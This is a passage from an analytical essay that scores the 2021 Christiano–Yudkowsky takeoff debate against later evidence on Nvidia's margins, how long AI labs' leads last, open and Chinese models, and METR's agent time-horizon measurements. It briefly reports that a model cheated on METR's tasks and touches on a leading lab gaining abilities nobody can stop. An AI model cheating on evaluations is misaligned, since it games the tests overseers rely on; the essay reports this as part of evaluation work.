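Christiano's forecast was about AI chips, while these figures cover the whole company. Data centers provided about 40% of Nvidia's revenue in late 2021 and provide 93% now, so the company's average markup could have risen even if the markup on AI chips fell from tenfold to fourfold. But Nvidia now sells whole racks full of memory and other parts that it buys from suppliers, which lowers the average. In 2023, two years after the forecast, analysts at Raymond James estimated that an H100, then Nvidia's leading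 AI chip, cost about $3,300 to make. Buyers were paying $25,000 or more, so the markup on the chip itself was still about eightfold.

### Nvidia's shares

Christiano also predicted that Nvidia's shares would lag those of other companies exposed to AI, even if they rose in a general boom. He said he had lost the same bet over the previous year, when his chip companies gained 50% and Nvidia 70%, but that this made him like the bet more for the next year. He was happy to compare Nvidia with TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of its chips, though he noted that TSMC was not very exposed to AI. Yudkowsky warned that a comparison of two stocks would be noisy.

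The share prices in the table are approximate. The index is the PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index, which tracks 30 chip companies, including Nvidia and TSMC.

| | September 2021 to September 2022 | September 2021 to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Down about 40% | 8.4 times as high |
| TSMC (US-listed shares) | Down about a third | 2.5 times as high |
| Chip index | Down about a quarter | 2.1 times as high |

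Christiano was right for a year and then badly wrong. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and demand for Nvidia's chips soared soon afterwards. Because he never set an end date, the bet can be judged a win or a loss, but an investor who kept following his advice would have missed most of the gains.

Nvidia did lag the PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index in 2026. The index was up 35.9% for the year on 2 December (EconoTimes, *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop*, 2026). Nvidia's shares stood at about $155 at the start of December (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Ends at $154.57 With Volume at 0.21 Times Five-Day Average*, 2026), about 17% lower than at the end of 2025. They had lost about 35% since October (中财网, *英伟达与博通强势领涨 芯片股一日增5000亿市值*, 2026).

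At least part of the fall is unrelated to rival chips. Nvidia delayed its quarterly filing, disclosed a serious weakness in its financial controls, and said senior managers had not reported relationships as its rules require. 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell nearly 8% on 4 December, and attributes that day's wider sell-off mainly to worries about OpenAI's revenue. Even at the start of December, Nvidia's shares were worth about seven times their September 2021 price, while the index was less than three times as high.

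### Why competition didn't remove the markup

Christiano said that he didn't really know the details of the chip market, and that he had already been wrong to expect Google to compete harder with Nvidia. But his Nvidia forecast, unlike his guesses about translation revenue, followed directly from his general view that nobody stays far ahead for long in a crowded, valuable field. Nvidia is therefore a fairer test of that view than translation prices are.

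Nvidia did get competitors. Amazon and AMD sell AI chips or rent them out, and in October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPUs. But Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $7.1 billion in late 2021 to $115.8 billion, and its margin also rose.

Existing software and a shortage of chips probably protected Nvidia. Programmers had been writing software for its chips since 2007, and moving to another chip takes time and money. Demand also outran supply, and when every maker can sell all the chips it can get, a rival's equally good chip doesn't force anyone to cut prices. Most of Nvidia's rivals depend on TSMC, as Nvidia does, and Nvidia reserves parts and manufacturing capacity far in advance. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter.

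The shortage helped TSMC as well. Its gross margin rose 8.2 percentage points, from 51.3% in the third quarter of 2021 to 59.5% four years later, and Nvidia's rose by the same amount over almost the same period. Christiano had expected the underlying silicon to become more expensive, but he thought that would hurt Nvidia. Instead, Nvidia passed the cost on to its customers.

The missed Nvidia forecast is evidence for Yudkowsky's objection that a competitor with nearly the same technology can be far less successful. It is weaker evidence about takeoff, because Christiano's argument depends on whether rivals can do nearly the same things, not on whether they earn as much. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, so Nvidia's large lead in profit never gave it, or its customers, a comparable lead in AI. The miss does show that five years of heavy investment may not be enough to close a commercial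 lead when the leader controls scarce supplies. Leads between AI laboratories could last for similar reasons if the other laboratories lack computing power.

Christiano's miss does not count in Yudkowsky's favor. Yudkowsky had remarked that a tenfold markup sounded "pretty un-Paul-ish," but when Christiano invited him to predict the opposite, he said he had no counterprediction. He said only that readers should be impressed if Christiano beat the market, and Christiano did worse than the market over five years.

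The verdict is *does not separate the two*. The two men agreed about translation quality, and Yudkowsky made no forecast about Nvidia or about Tesla in 2024. Their one real disagreement about timing was whether companion chatbots would reach $1 billion a year before cars could drive anywhere, but they gave no odds and agreed on no criteria for settling it.

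## Did one laboratory pull far ahead of the rest?

No laboratory has held a long lead since the early 2020s. Rivals took 14 months to publicly match GPT-3 and about a year to match GPT-4, but since late 2024 most leading models have lost first place within about three months. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months, and Chinese models trail American ones by a similar margin. This is closer to Christiano's expectations than to Yudkowsky's. But laboratories do not release all their models, and a lead of a few months would matter far more if AI progress sped up.

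### What each side expected

If AI improves in small steps, several developers should be near the front at any time. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* contrasts this with a sudden jump by one laboratory, and predicts that powerful models will spread more widely if progress is continuous.

In a November 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that many people usually work in any field worth a lot of money. He also expected large groups to beat small ones systematically, because companies can raise huge sums and hire huge numbers of people. He guessed that a year of software progress was worth about a doubling of hardware, so even a very clever team with better ideas would need a great deal of computing power.

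Yudkowsky thought major advances often begin as secrets, things that somebody could know but hardly anyone does. He gave the example of somebody spending $1 billion on the key path to AGI before anyone else has spent $100 million. Christiano agreed, "for some operationalization," that his own view rules this out, which makes that view easier to test. Yudkowsky could imagine an industry where dozens of companies added small improvements, but he said it would be "drastically unlike today's AI research" and refused to assume it.

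Companies don't publish what they spend on each method, but a time lag can serve as a proxy for the tenfold gap in spending. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, tenfold growth takes about 23 months, so a laboratory that spent ten times as much as its rivals on a method would be roughly two years ahead of them.

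### How long leads have lasted

| Leading model | Released | Rival that matched or passed it | Lead | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs), August 2021 | 14 months | Size and developers' own tests |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic), March 2024 | 12 months | Developers' own tests and users' votes |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), March 2025 | 3 months | Epoch Capabilities Index |
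| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google), November 2025 | 3 months | Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | February 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI), March 2026 | 2 weeks | Epoch Capabilities Index |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), by mid-June 2026 | Under 2 months | Artificial Analysis index |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), November 2026 | 2 months | Epoch Capabilities Index |

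On the two indexes, which each combine many tests into one score, a rival counts as matching a model if it scores at least as high. Earlier matches are more debatable. Jurassic-1 had 178 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion and did about as well on its developer's tests. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 on Anthropic's tests and then on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers. Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023 and released in February 2024, had scores comparable to GPT-4's on Google's tests. If its release counts as the match, GPT-4's lead was 11 months.

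Measuring leads one model at a time makes a laboratory's lead look shorter, because the laboratory can release a better model before anyone catches up. OpenAI held the top score for more than six months starting with the first reasoning models in September 2024, and again for about three months starting in March 2026.

Anthropic led in November 2026. Its Claude Fable 5.2 scored five points above GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's index, a gap equal to about four months of progress at the recent rate. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within days, and on 17 November the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it second, behind Fable 5.2.

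These lags support Christiano. Leads got shorter as spending rose, and none came close to two years.

### AlphaFold 2 and TSMC

Yudkowsky's best example of a laboratory with secrets was DeepMind, which built AlphaFold 2, a program for predicting the shapes of proteins. In a September 2021 discussion with Christiano, he argued that most of the program's pieces probably had precedents, but that only DeepMind knew how to combine them into something so complicated. The evidence up to then supports him. At the 2020 round of CASP, a protein prediction contest, AlphaFold 2 scored more than twice as high in the organizers' ranking as the next team.

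But DeepMind's lead was short. In July 2021 a group at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, which drew on what DeepMind had said about its method and came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. DeepMind published its own code the same day. In May 2024 DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 and withheld the code, but outside groups built rough equivalents within four to six months. A secret can put one laboratory far ahead, as Yudkowsky said, but so far such leads haven't lasted long once rivals knew what was possible.

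Christiano said he didn't know what AlphaFold 2 was good for and guessed its value was small. He later said that a big AI application from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. AlphaFold 2 partly fits that description. The field was small by the standards of today's AI industry, and the work won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, though it has not become a large business. AlphaFold 2 came before the debate, so neither man gets credit for predicting it.

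Yudkowsky's other example, the chip manufacturer TSMC, has held up better. He pointed out that TSMC had an advantage nobody shared, although its competitors were also investing billions. According to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, TSMC was still so important in 2026 that its chief executive could say its supply of chips, rather than electricity, was holding back AI, and a Broadcom executive agreed (CNAS 2026).

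Christiano argued in 2021 that nobody had tried very hard to overtake TSMC because the reward was tiny compared with the sums he expected AI to attract. That explanation is weaker now that AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year and can't get enough chips. Still, TSMC sells to most of the leading American developers, so its lead doesn't put any one of them ahead. Its lead does help the United States against China, because export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy.

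### Open and closed models

The gap between open-weight and closed models shows how quickly advances spread beyond the companies that made them. Epoch AI estimated this gap for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 by looking for the most recent date when the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model.

To decide what counts as clearly better, Epoch AI recalculated its index many times on random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations, a generous standard that a probably worse model can still meet. By this standard the average gap was four months. It rises to six if the open model must have the higher score.

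Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152 in April 2026, five months after Gemini 3 Pro scored 153. Kimi was therefore at least five months behind on the strict test, though the two could count as level on the generous one.

The gap in scores averaged 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the reasoning models' rate of 14 points a year. Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests that their developers can't practise on.

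Other measures agree fairly well. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for the same skills, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model that was only 3.4 months old. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, where Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

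Open models used to lag further behind in some comparisons. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, averaged results on four tests and found that an open model first matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-3.5 Turbo came out. DeepSeek's V3 then roughly matched GPT-4o seven months after its release. On Epoch AI's index, the lag averaged three months from 2023 to October 2025 and has not shrunk lately. Open models have followed closely for years, which fits Christiano's view, but they haven't caught up.

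### China and the United States

Around the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that every leading model since 2023 had come from the United States. It estimated that Chinese models had trailed by an average of 7 months, and that the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months.

The gap looks smaller as a percentage, but a percentage doesn't measure how long the gap takes to close. The 8-point gap between open and closed models on Epoch AI's index is only about 5% of the top score, yet it takes months to make up. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models trailed by 6% in June 2026, compared with 10–15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gives about 3% in October.

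The latest reports say the gap is growing. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of competing developers in China. This is the kind of crowded field Christiano expected, although the Chinese developers trail the leaders.

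### A large gap in computing power

China is much further behind in computing power than in the ability of its models. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI sites, built by Huawei in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and from that how much power the computers could use. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings.

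Horinger has an estimated computing power equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. The record for a single site was about 80,000 in August 2024, so Horinger is roughly 27 months behind. Chip supply explains much of this gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

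The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year, so a developer with one-fourteenth of the leader's computing power and equally good methods should be about a year and a half behind. Chinese developers are less than half that far behind.

One reason is that American computing power is split among many projects. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, estimated that Google had only about 15% of the world's advanced computing power and OpenAI 5–10%, while DeepSeek had barely 1%. Who leads depends on how much computing power goes into a single project, so China could catch up or even pull ahead if it concentrated its chips better than the United States did. This counts against the simple argument that the country with the most chips must pull far ahead.

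### Copying a rival's answers

Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers from scratch.

Some of Epoch AI's training figures are consistent with this. It estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much computation to train Kimi K2.5 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi came out less than six months later and scored only two points lower. Ordinary efficiency improvements over that time would cut the computation needed by a little more than half, which leaves a factor of about five unexplained. Distillation may account for some of it, but so may better data, and the figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

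In November 2026 the US government and American laboratories tried to cut off this help by acting against smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and distillation (Parekh 2026, *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*). Anthropic had argued in May that closing such loopholes could give the United States a lasting lead through 2028, The Decoder reported. If the Chinese lag now grows well beyond nine months, copying and American chips were probably a large part of why it had stayed short.

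That would weaken Christiano's case. He expected leads to be short because many groups would be searching for the same improvements. A company that relies on copying needs the leader to keep selling access to its best model, and a laboratory close to AGI might stop doing so. But copying doesn't explain well how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep overtaking one another, because learning from a rival's answers doesn't easily produce a better model than the rival's.

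### Models that laboratories keep to themselves

Public rankings leave out unreleased models. Companies hold models back for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so a laboratory could have a large lead that outsiders can't see.

This has already distorted some of the lags in the table. DeepMind trained Gopher, a language model larger than GPT-3, in November and December 2020 but did not disclose it for a year. Its real lag behind GPT-3 was about seven months, half the public figure. For GPT-4, release dates instead understate how far rivals lagged, because OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. OpenAI also announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it the following April. No rival matched o3 on Epoch AI's index until July 2025, so OpenAI led by nearly seven months if we count from the announcement. However, the version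 it released may have been better than the one it announced.

Hidden models make the leader's real lead longer than its public one only if it holds models back for longer than its rivals do. There is little public evidence on this. Putera, writing on LessWrong, quotes an account of a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that describes the internal research model that produced the proof as "roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1." That suggests a modest lead over public models in this case. But Anthropic has reported an unreleased model with much lower loss than its predecessors. Neither report shows what the developer's competitors have. Yudkowsky's view could still be right, but hidden models are not evidence for it.

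### Who can afford to compete

Competing at the frontier of AI now costs tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the data center had cost $35.8 billion by August and will have cost $58 billion by early 2027. Few companies can afford that, and with fewer competitors, one is more likely to get far ahead.

Renting computing capacity has so far made it harder for one laboratory to pull far ahead. Anthropic, for example, uses Colossus 2, a data center owned by SpaceX, which also develops AI. Several companies, including Microsoft and Meta, have held the record for the largest site. In April 2026, Meta released a model that scored within three points of the best.

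High costs also support Christiano's claim that large groups beat small ones. Yudkowsky objected that small software teams often beat big corporations between 1980 and 2000, and he blamed regulation for the change since then. In AI, small teams have produced important ideas, but every model in the table from GPT-4 onwards came from a company backed by billions of dollars.

### When a short lead becomes decisive

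Whether three months is a short lead depends on how fast the field is moving. Christiano made a similar point when he said humanity's competitors were "tens of millions of years behind," a reasonable gap for evolution but a very long one for companies.

At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a three-month lead equals about 3.5 points. If progress became ten times faster, the same lead would equal 35 points, about the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

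Christiano's own picture of takeoff can produce such a lead. He described AI that doubles the speed of AI research, doubles it again after six months, and again after another three. If each doubling keeps taking half as long as the last, research reaches 32 times its original speed a little over 11 months after the first doubling. A rival three months behind on the same path would be at only four times the original speed. Both laboratories improve smoothly and the rival stays three months behind, but the leader could still gain the ability to do things that nobody else can stop.

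Shortages of chips or slow experiments might end the doublings early. The leader might also have to sell its best systems to pay for the next ones, which would help its rivals catch up. Neither side has shown whether these limits would be strong enough to keep one laboratory from pulling far ahead.

The verdict is *favours continuity*. Christiano expected rising investment to make it hard for anyone to get far ahead, and Yudkowsky thought such a close field would be unusual. The evidence is probably worth less than one bit, because neither man gave odds and Yudkowsky had said he could entertain the possibility of a close field. It also covers only the years before AGI, and Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with the lead one laboratory might have at the end.

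## Have AI agents improved gradually?

AI agents have improved gradually by the best available measure, the length of task they can finish. That length has grown at a fairly steady exponential rate since 2019, and no model has clearly broken away from the trend. But growth has sped up, and an agent can now go from always failing at a task to always succeeding within about a year. The overall record fits Christiano's forecast only slightly better than Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky had allowed for almost any outcome.

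An AI agent is a model that takes many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, to finish a task. To fix a software bug, for example, an agent can open the files, change the code, run the tests and try again if they fail, whereas a chatbot asked about the bug replies once.

Long tasks are hard because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't repair its mistakes, has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.5%, it has an even chance of completing 138. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can complete at the same odds, so steady improvement in reliability can produce exponential growth in task length.

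### What each side expected

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed agents mainly using the example of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. Christiano expected coding assistants to start out poor, improve in small steps, and greatly speed up programming before any crisis. Yudkowsky thought they might either stagnate for five years or spread to most programmers within two.

Programmers took up AI tools almost as fast as in Yudkowsky's quicker case. In surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 44% of respondents used them in 2023 and 62% in 2024. But most of those tools only completed lines of code or answered questions. Christiano's forecast was about how well AI could do the work, which adoption rates don't measure.

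### Timing tasks on people

The evaluation organization METR measures AI agents by how long skilled people need for the same work, a method described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR pays professionals, averaging about five years' experience, to do each task as quickly as they can. It averages the successful times on a logarithmic scale, and uses experts' estimates where it has no reliable times. An agent then attempts each task six times, a program checks the results, and reviewers look for cheating.

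Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline. On this curve, the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^*s*, where *t* is the length of the task, *s* is how sharply success falls off, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h* the odds are even, so the horizon is the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%. If the success rate follows a logistic curve in the natural logarithm of task length, these figures give a slope, *s*, of about 0.8. GPT-5 should then succeed on about 85% of 15-minute tasks and 27% of eight-hour tasks.

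A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. An agent with that horizon can't necessarily do everything a person does in two hours. METR's tasks are self-contained, so the fair comparison is with a new hire who doesn't know the project. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

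### From seven months to less than four

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years, or grown by a factor of about 3.3 each year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a horizon of about an hour but could reliably finish only tasks of a few minutes.

The doubling time has since shortened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. With the new tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it was about 3.6 months by November 2026. At that rate, the time horizon grows tenfold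 in a year.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of the labs' computing budgets. Growth had not slowed by November.

| Model | METR published | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | About 1 hour | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1 to 4.5 hours |
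| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | 1.8 to 20 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week | |

Opus 4.6 looks most like a jump, since it came out less than three months after Opus 4.5 with more than double the time horizon. A trend that starts from GPT-5 and doubles every 131 days reaches about 6 hours by Opus 4.6's release. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, which put it one doubling, or a little over four months, ahead of the trend. In September, GPT-6 Astra was about five months ahead of the same trend, with a horizon of roughly 40 hours. So growth has sped up slightly, and the lead over the trend has barely increased since Opus 4.6.

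Greenblatt had thought there were reasonably good arguments that a huge increase in reinforcement learning would bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, about eight months ahead of trend. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Greenblatt noted that there had been no very large jumps in progress, even though several companies had trained much larger models than GPT-4.

### How reliable is the trend?

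Forecasters rely heavily on METR's chart. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." The chart's growth rate is more trustworthy than its individual time horizons.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for error in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that stretches all the times equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The check could not rule out that METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the slope.

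*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions time horizons as a unit for measuring AI progress. Fithian used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

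The best models passed through that easy stretch in roughly 2023 and 2024. If Fithian is right, the chart exaggerates progress in those years compared with progress since, and ability has accelerated more than the chart suggests. But he finds that outside that stretch, difficulty rises almost evenly with the logarithm of length, including at the lengths that matter now.

### When the tasks ran out

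By early 2026 the best agents could do most of METR's tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 METR software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR needs tasks that an agent fails to locate the agent's time horizon. Because Opus 4.6 failed so few, the data can't rule out a much longer horizon, and its interval reaches 66 hours.

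That interval runs from slightly behind the 6-hour trend to about 15 months ahead of it, so the test could not have distinguished a break in the trend from an ordinary release. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* likewise complains that Opus 4.6 might be a year ahead of the trend without the chart showing it. The newsletter Understanding AI argues that this one uncertain score was a major reason for the impression that progress was accelerating.

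Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours with these tasks are unreliable. In June 2026 it could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated.

METR released a new collection of far longer, more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add in their title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." Most of the human completion times for these tasks are estimates, since few people will spend weeks on a test task. The figure of a work week for GPT-6 Astra should therefore have wide error bars too.

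Cotra's forecasts show that the pace was hard to judge even for people in the field. In January 2026, her median forecast for the best time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. By March she thought this was much too low and guessed over 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a work week is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess, though the new tasks differ somewhat from the ones she had in mind.

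### Work that a program can't check

A program can check the answers to all of METR's original tasks, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks like these. In 2025 METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of it was good enough for a maintainer to accept without changes.

The November collection includes tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

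In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the benchmark with AI's performance on work inside AI companies. On the tasks that staff actually gave to AI, the 80% horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's trend to the same models gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly 9 hours and 6 hours. He also finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolated one.

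Part of this gap comes from comparing different kinds of tasks. Staff bring AI messy problems with missing context, and they probably bring harder ones as the models improve. But the pattern also fits Yudkowsky's expectation that measures people work to improve would rise steadily while the gap between them and everyday work widened, though he attached no odds to it.

The Remote Labor Index is a useful check because people grade it rather than programs. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including video animation, architectural drawings, game development and data analysis. The typical project had taken a person about 11 hours. The score is the share of projects on which judges decide that a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

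| Date | Agent | Projects at least as good | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best at launch | 2.5% | 1 to 39 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About 21% | 1 to 4 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 1 to 1.4 |

Anthropic published the two later scores in November. In a little over a year, the number of successful projects rose from six of 240 to about 99, a roughly 27-fold increase in the odds of success. Fable 5.2 gained in about two months what had taken nearly four at the average rate, which is slightly faster than the trend but not a clear break from it. Nobody could train a model on this work simply by checking its answers, so the gains count against the idea that progress is confined to tasks a program can check. However, freelance projects come with a complete brief, which ordinary office work often lacks. In Hong's tests, Fable 5.2 still fell short of an employee's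 standard.

### Developers with and without AI

Benchmarks can't show whether agents save people time. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI.

The developers had instead forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and outside experts had forecast a cut of 38–39%, according to METR's summary on the website of the mathematics educator 3Blue1Brown. Even afterwards, the developers believed that AI had saved them about 20% of their time. The result applies to people who already knew their code thoroughly, and they spent much of their time checking and correcting what the AI wrote.

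METR began a second trial that August and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but the uncertainty ranges for both groups included zero. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because some developers had refused to take part, or held back tasks, rather than risk working without AI. This makes later trials of this kind difficult to run. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also warned that its collection of tasks was nearly used up.

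The two trials fit Christiano's sequence of poor assistants followed by less poor ones. The tools in the first trial slowed experts down, and a year later the tools were probably helping some of them a little. Neither trial shows the large speed-up in programming that he also expected, but both predate the strongest agents of 2026.

### Two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo has twice published a scenario that gives dates for developments in AI, which makes his expectations easier to check than most. He wrote the first, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021. In it, chatbots become a craze, training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and AI plays the board game Diplomacy at expert level in 2025. Capable AI assistants arrive in 2026, built by combining the general knowledge of language models with the training methods of game-playing AI.

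That is close to how developers built today's agents, which they began selling in 2025. The Diplomacy prediction came true early, when Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top tenth of human players in November 2022. "AI 2027", his second scenario, says the first "got many things wrong" but foresaw step-by-step reasoning, chip export controls and $100 million training runs. Kokotajlo co-wrote "AI 2027", so this is partly a self-assessment, and it is more specific about the correct predictions than the wrong ones.

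The second scenario, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025. Kokotajlo wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In the scenario, unreliable agents appear in mid-2025, AI automates much of coding in 2026, superhuman programmers arrive in early 2027, and superintelligence follows before the end of that year. The order of events has held up well so far, but the dates were too early.

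One commenter on tdo's post pointed out that *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by August 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and that the best model had scored 75%. Another noted that the scenario's curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, and doubted that any model would come close that year. None did, and the best reached about half an hour. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its scenario and found that the numerical measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

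Naam judges the scenario more harshly, putting its forecast horizons at more than 100 times those inside OpenAI and Google. But *AI 2027* forecast horizons for benchmark tasks, not for everything that staff ask of an AI. Dividing his ratios for the scenario by his ratios for METR's trend puts the forecast about three times too high for benchmark tasks. At a doubling every 3.6 months, that means progress was about six months behind the scenario. Eight months earlier, the forecast had been about eight times too high, though that comparison used measured horizons and this one uses extrapolated ones.

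The scenarios' partial success doesn't favour either side. *What 2026 Looks Like* ends in 2026, before any takeoff, and *AI 2027* describes steady improvement leading to a very fast takeoff. That takeoff depends on agents speeding up AI research, and most of that part of the scenario is still to come.

### From never to always

METR's data can be used to estimate how suddenly performance on a single task changes when the overall trend is steady. Tasks of similar length vary in difficulty. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

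The third of tasks with mixed results are the ones an agent is in the middle of learning to do. On GPT-5's curve, success rises from one third to two thirds when the horizon grows about 5.5 times, so a task should take roughly two and a half doublings to pass from "never" to "always." That would have taken 17 months at the old pace of seven months per doubling, and would take about nine at 3.6 months per doubling. The estimate is rough, and a flatter curve like that of Opus 4.5 would stretch the nine months to a year or more.

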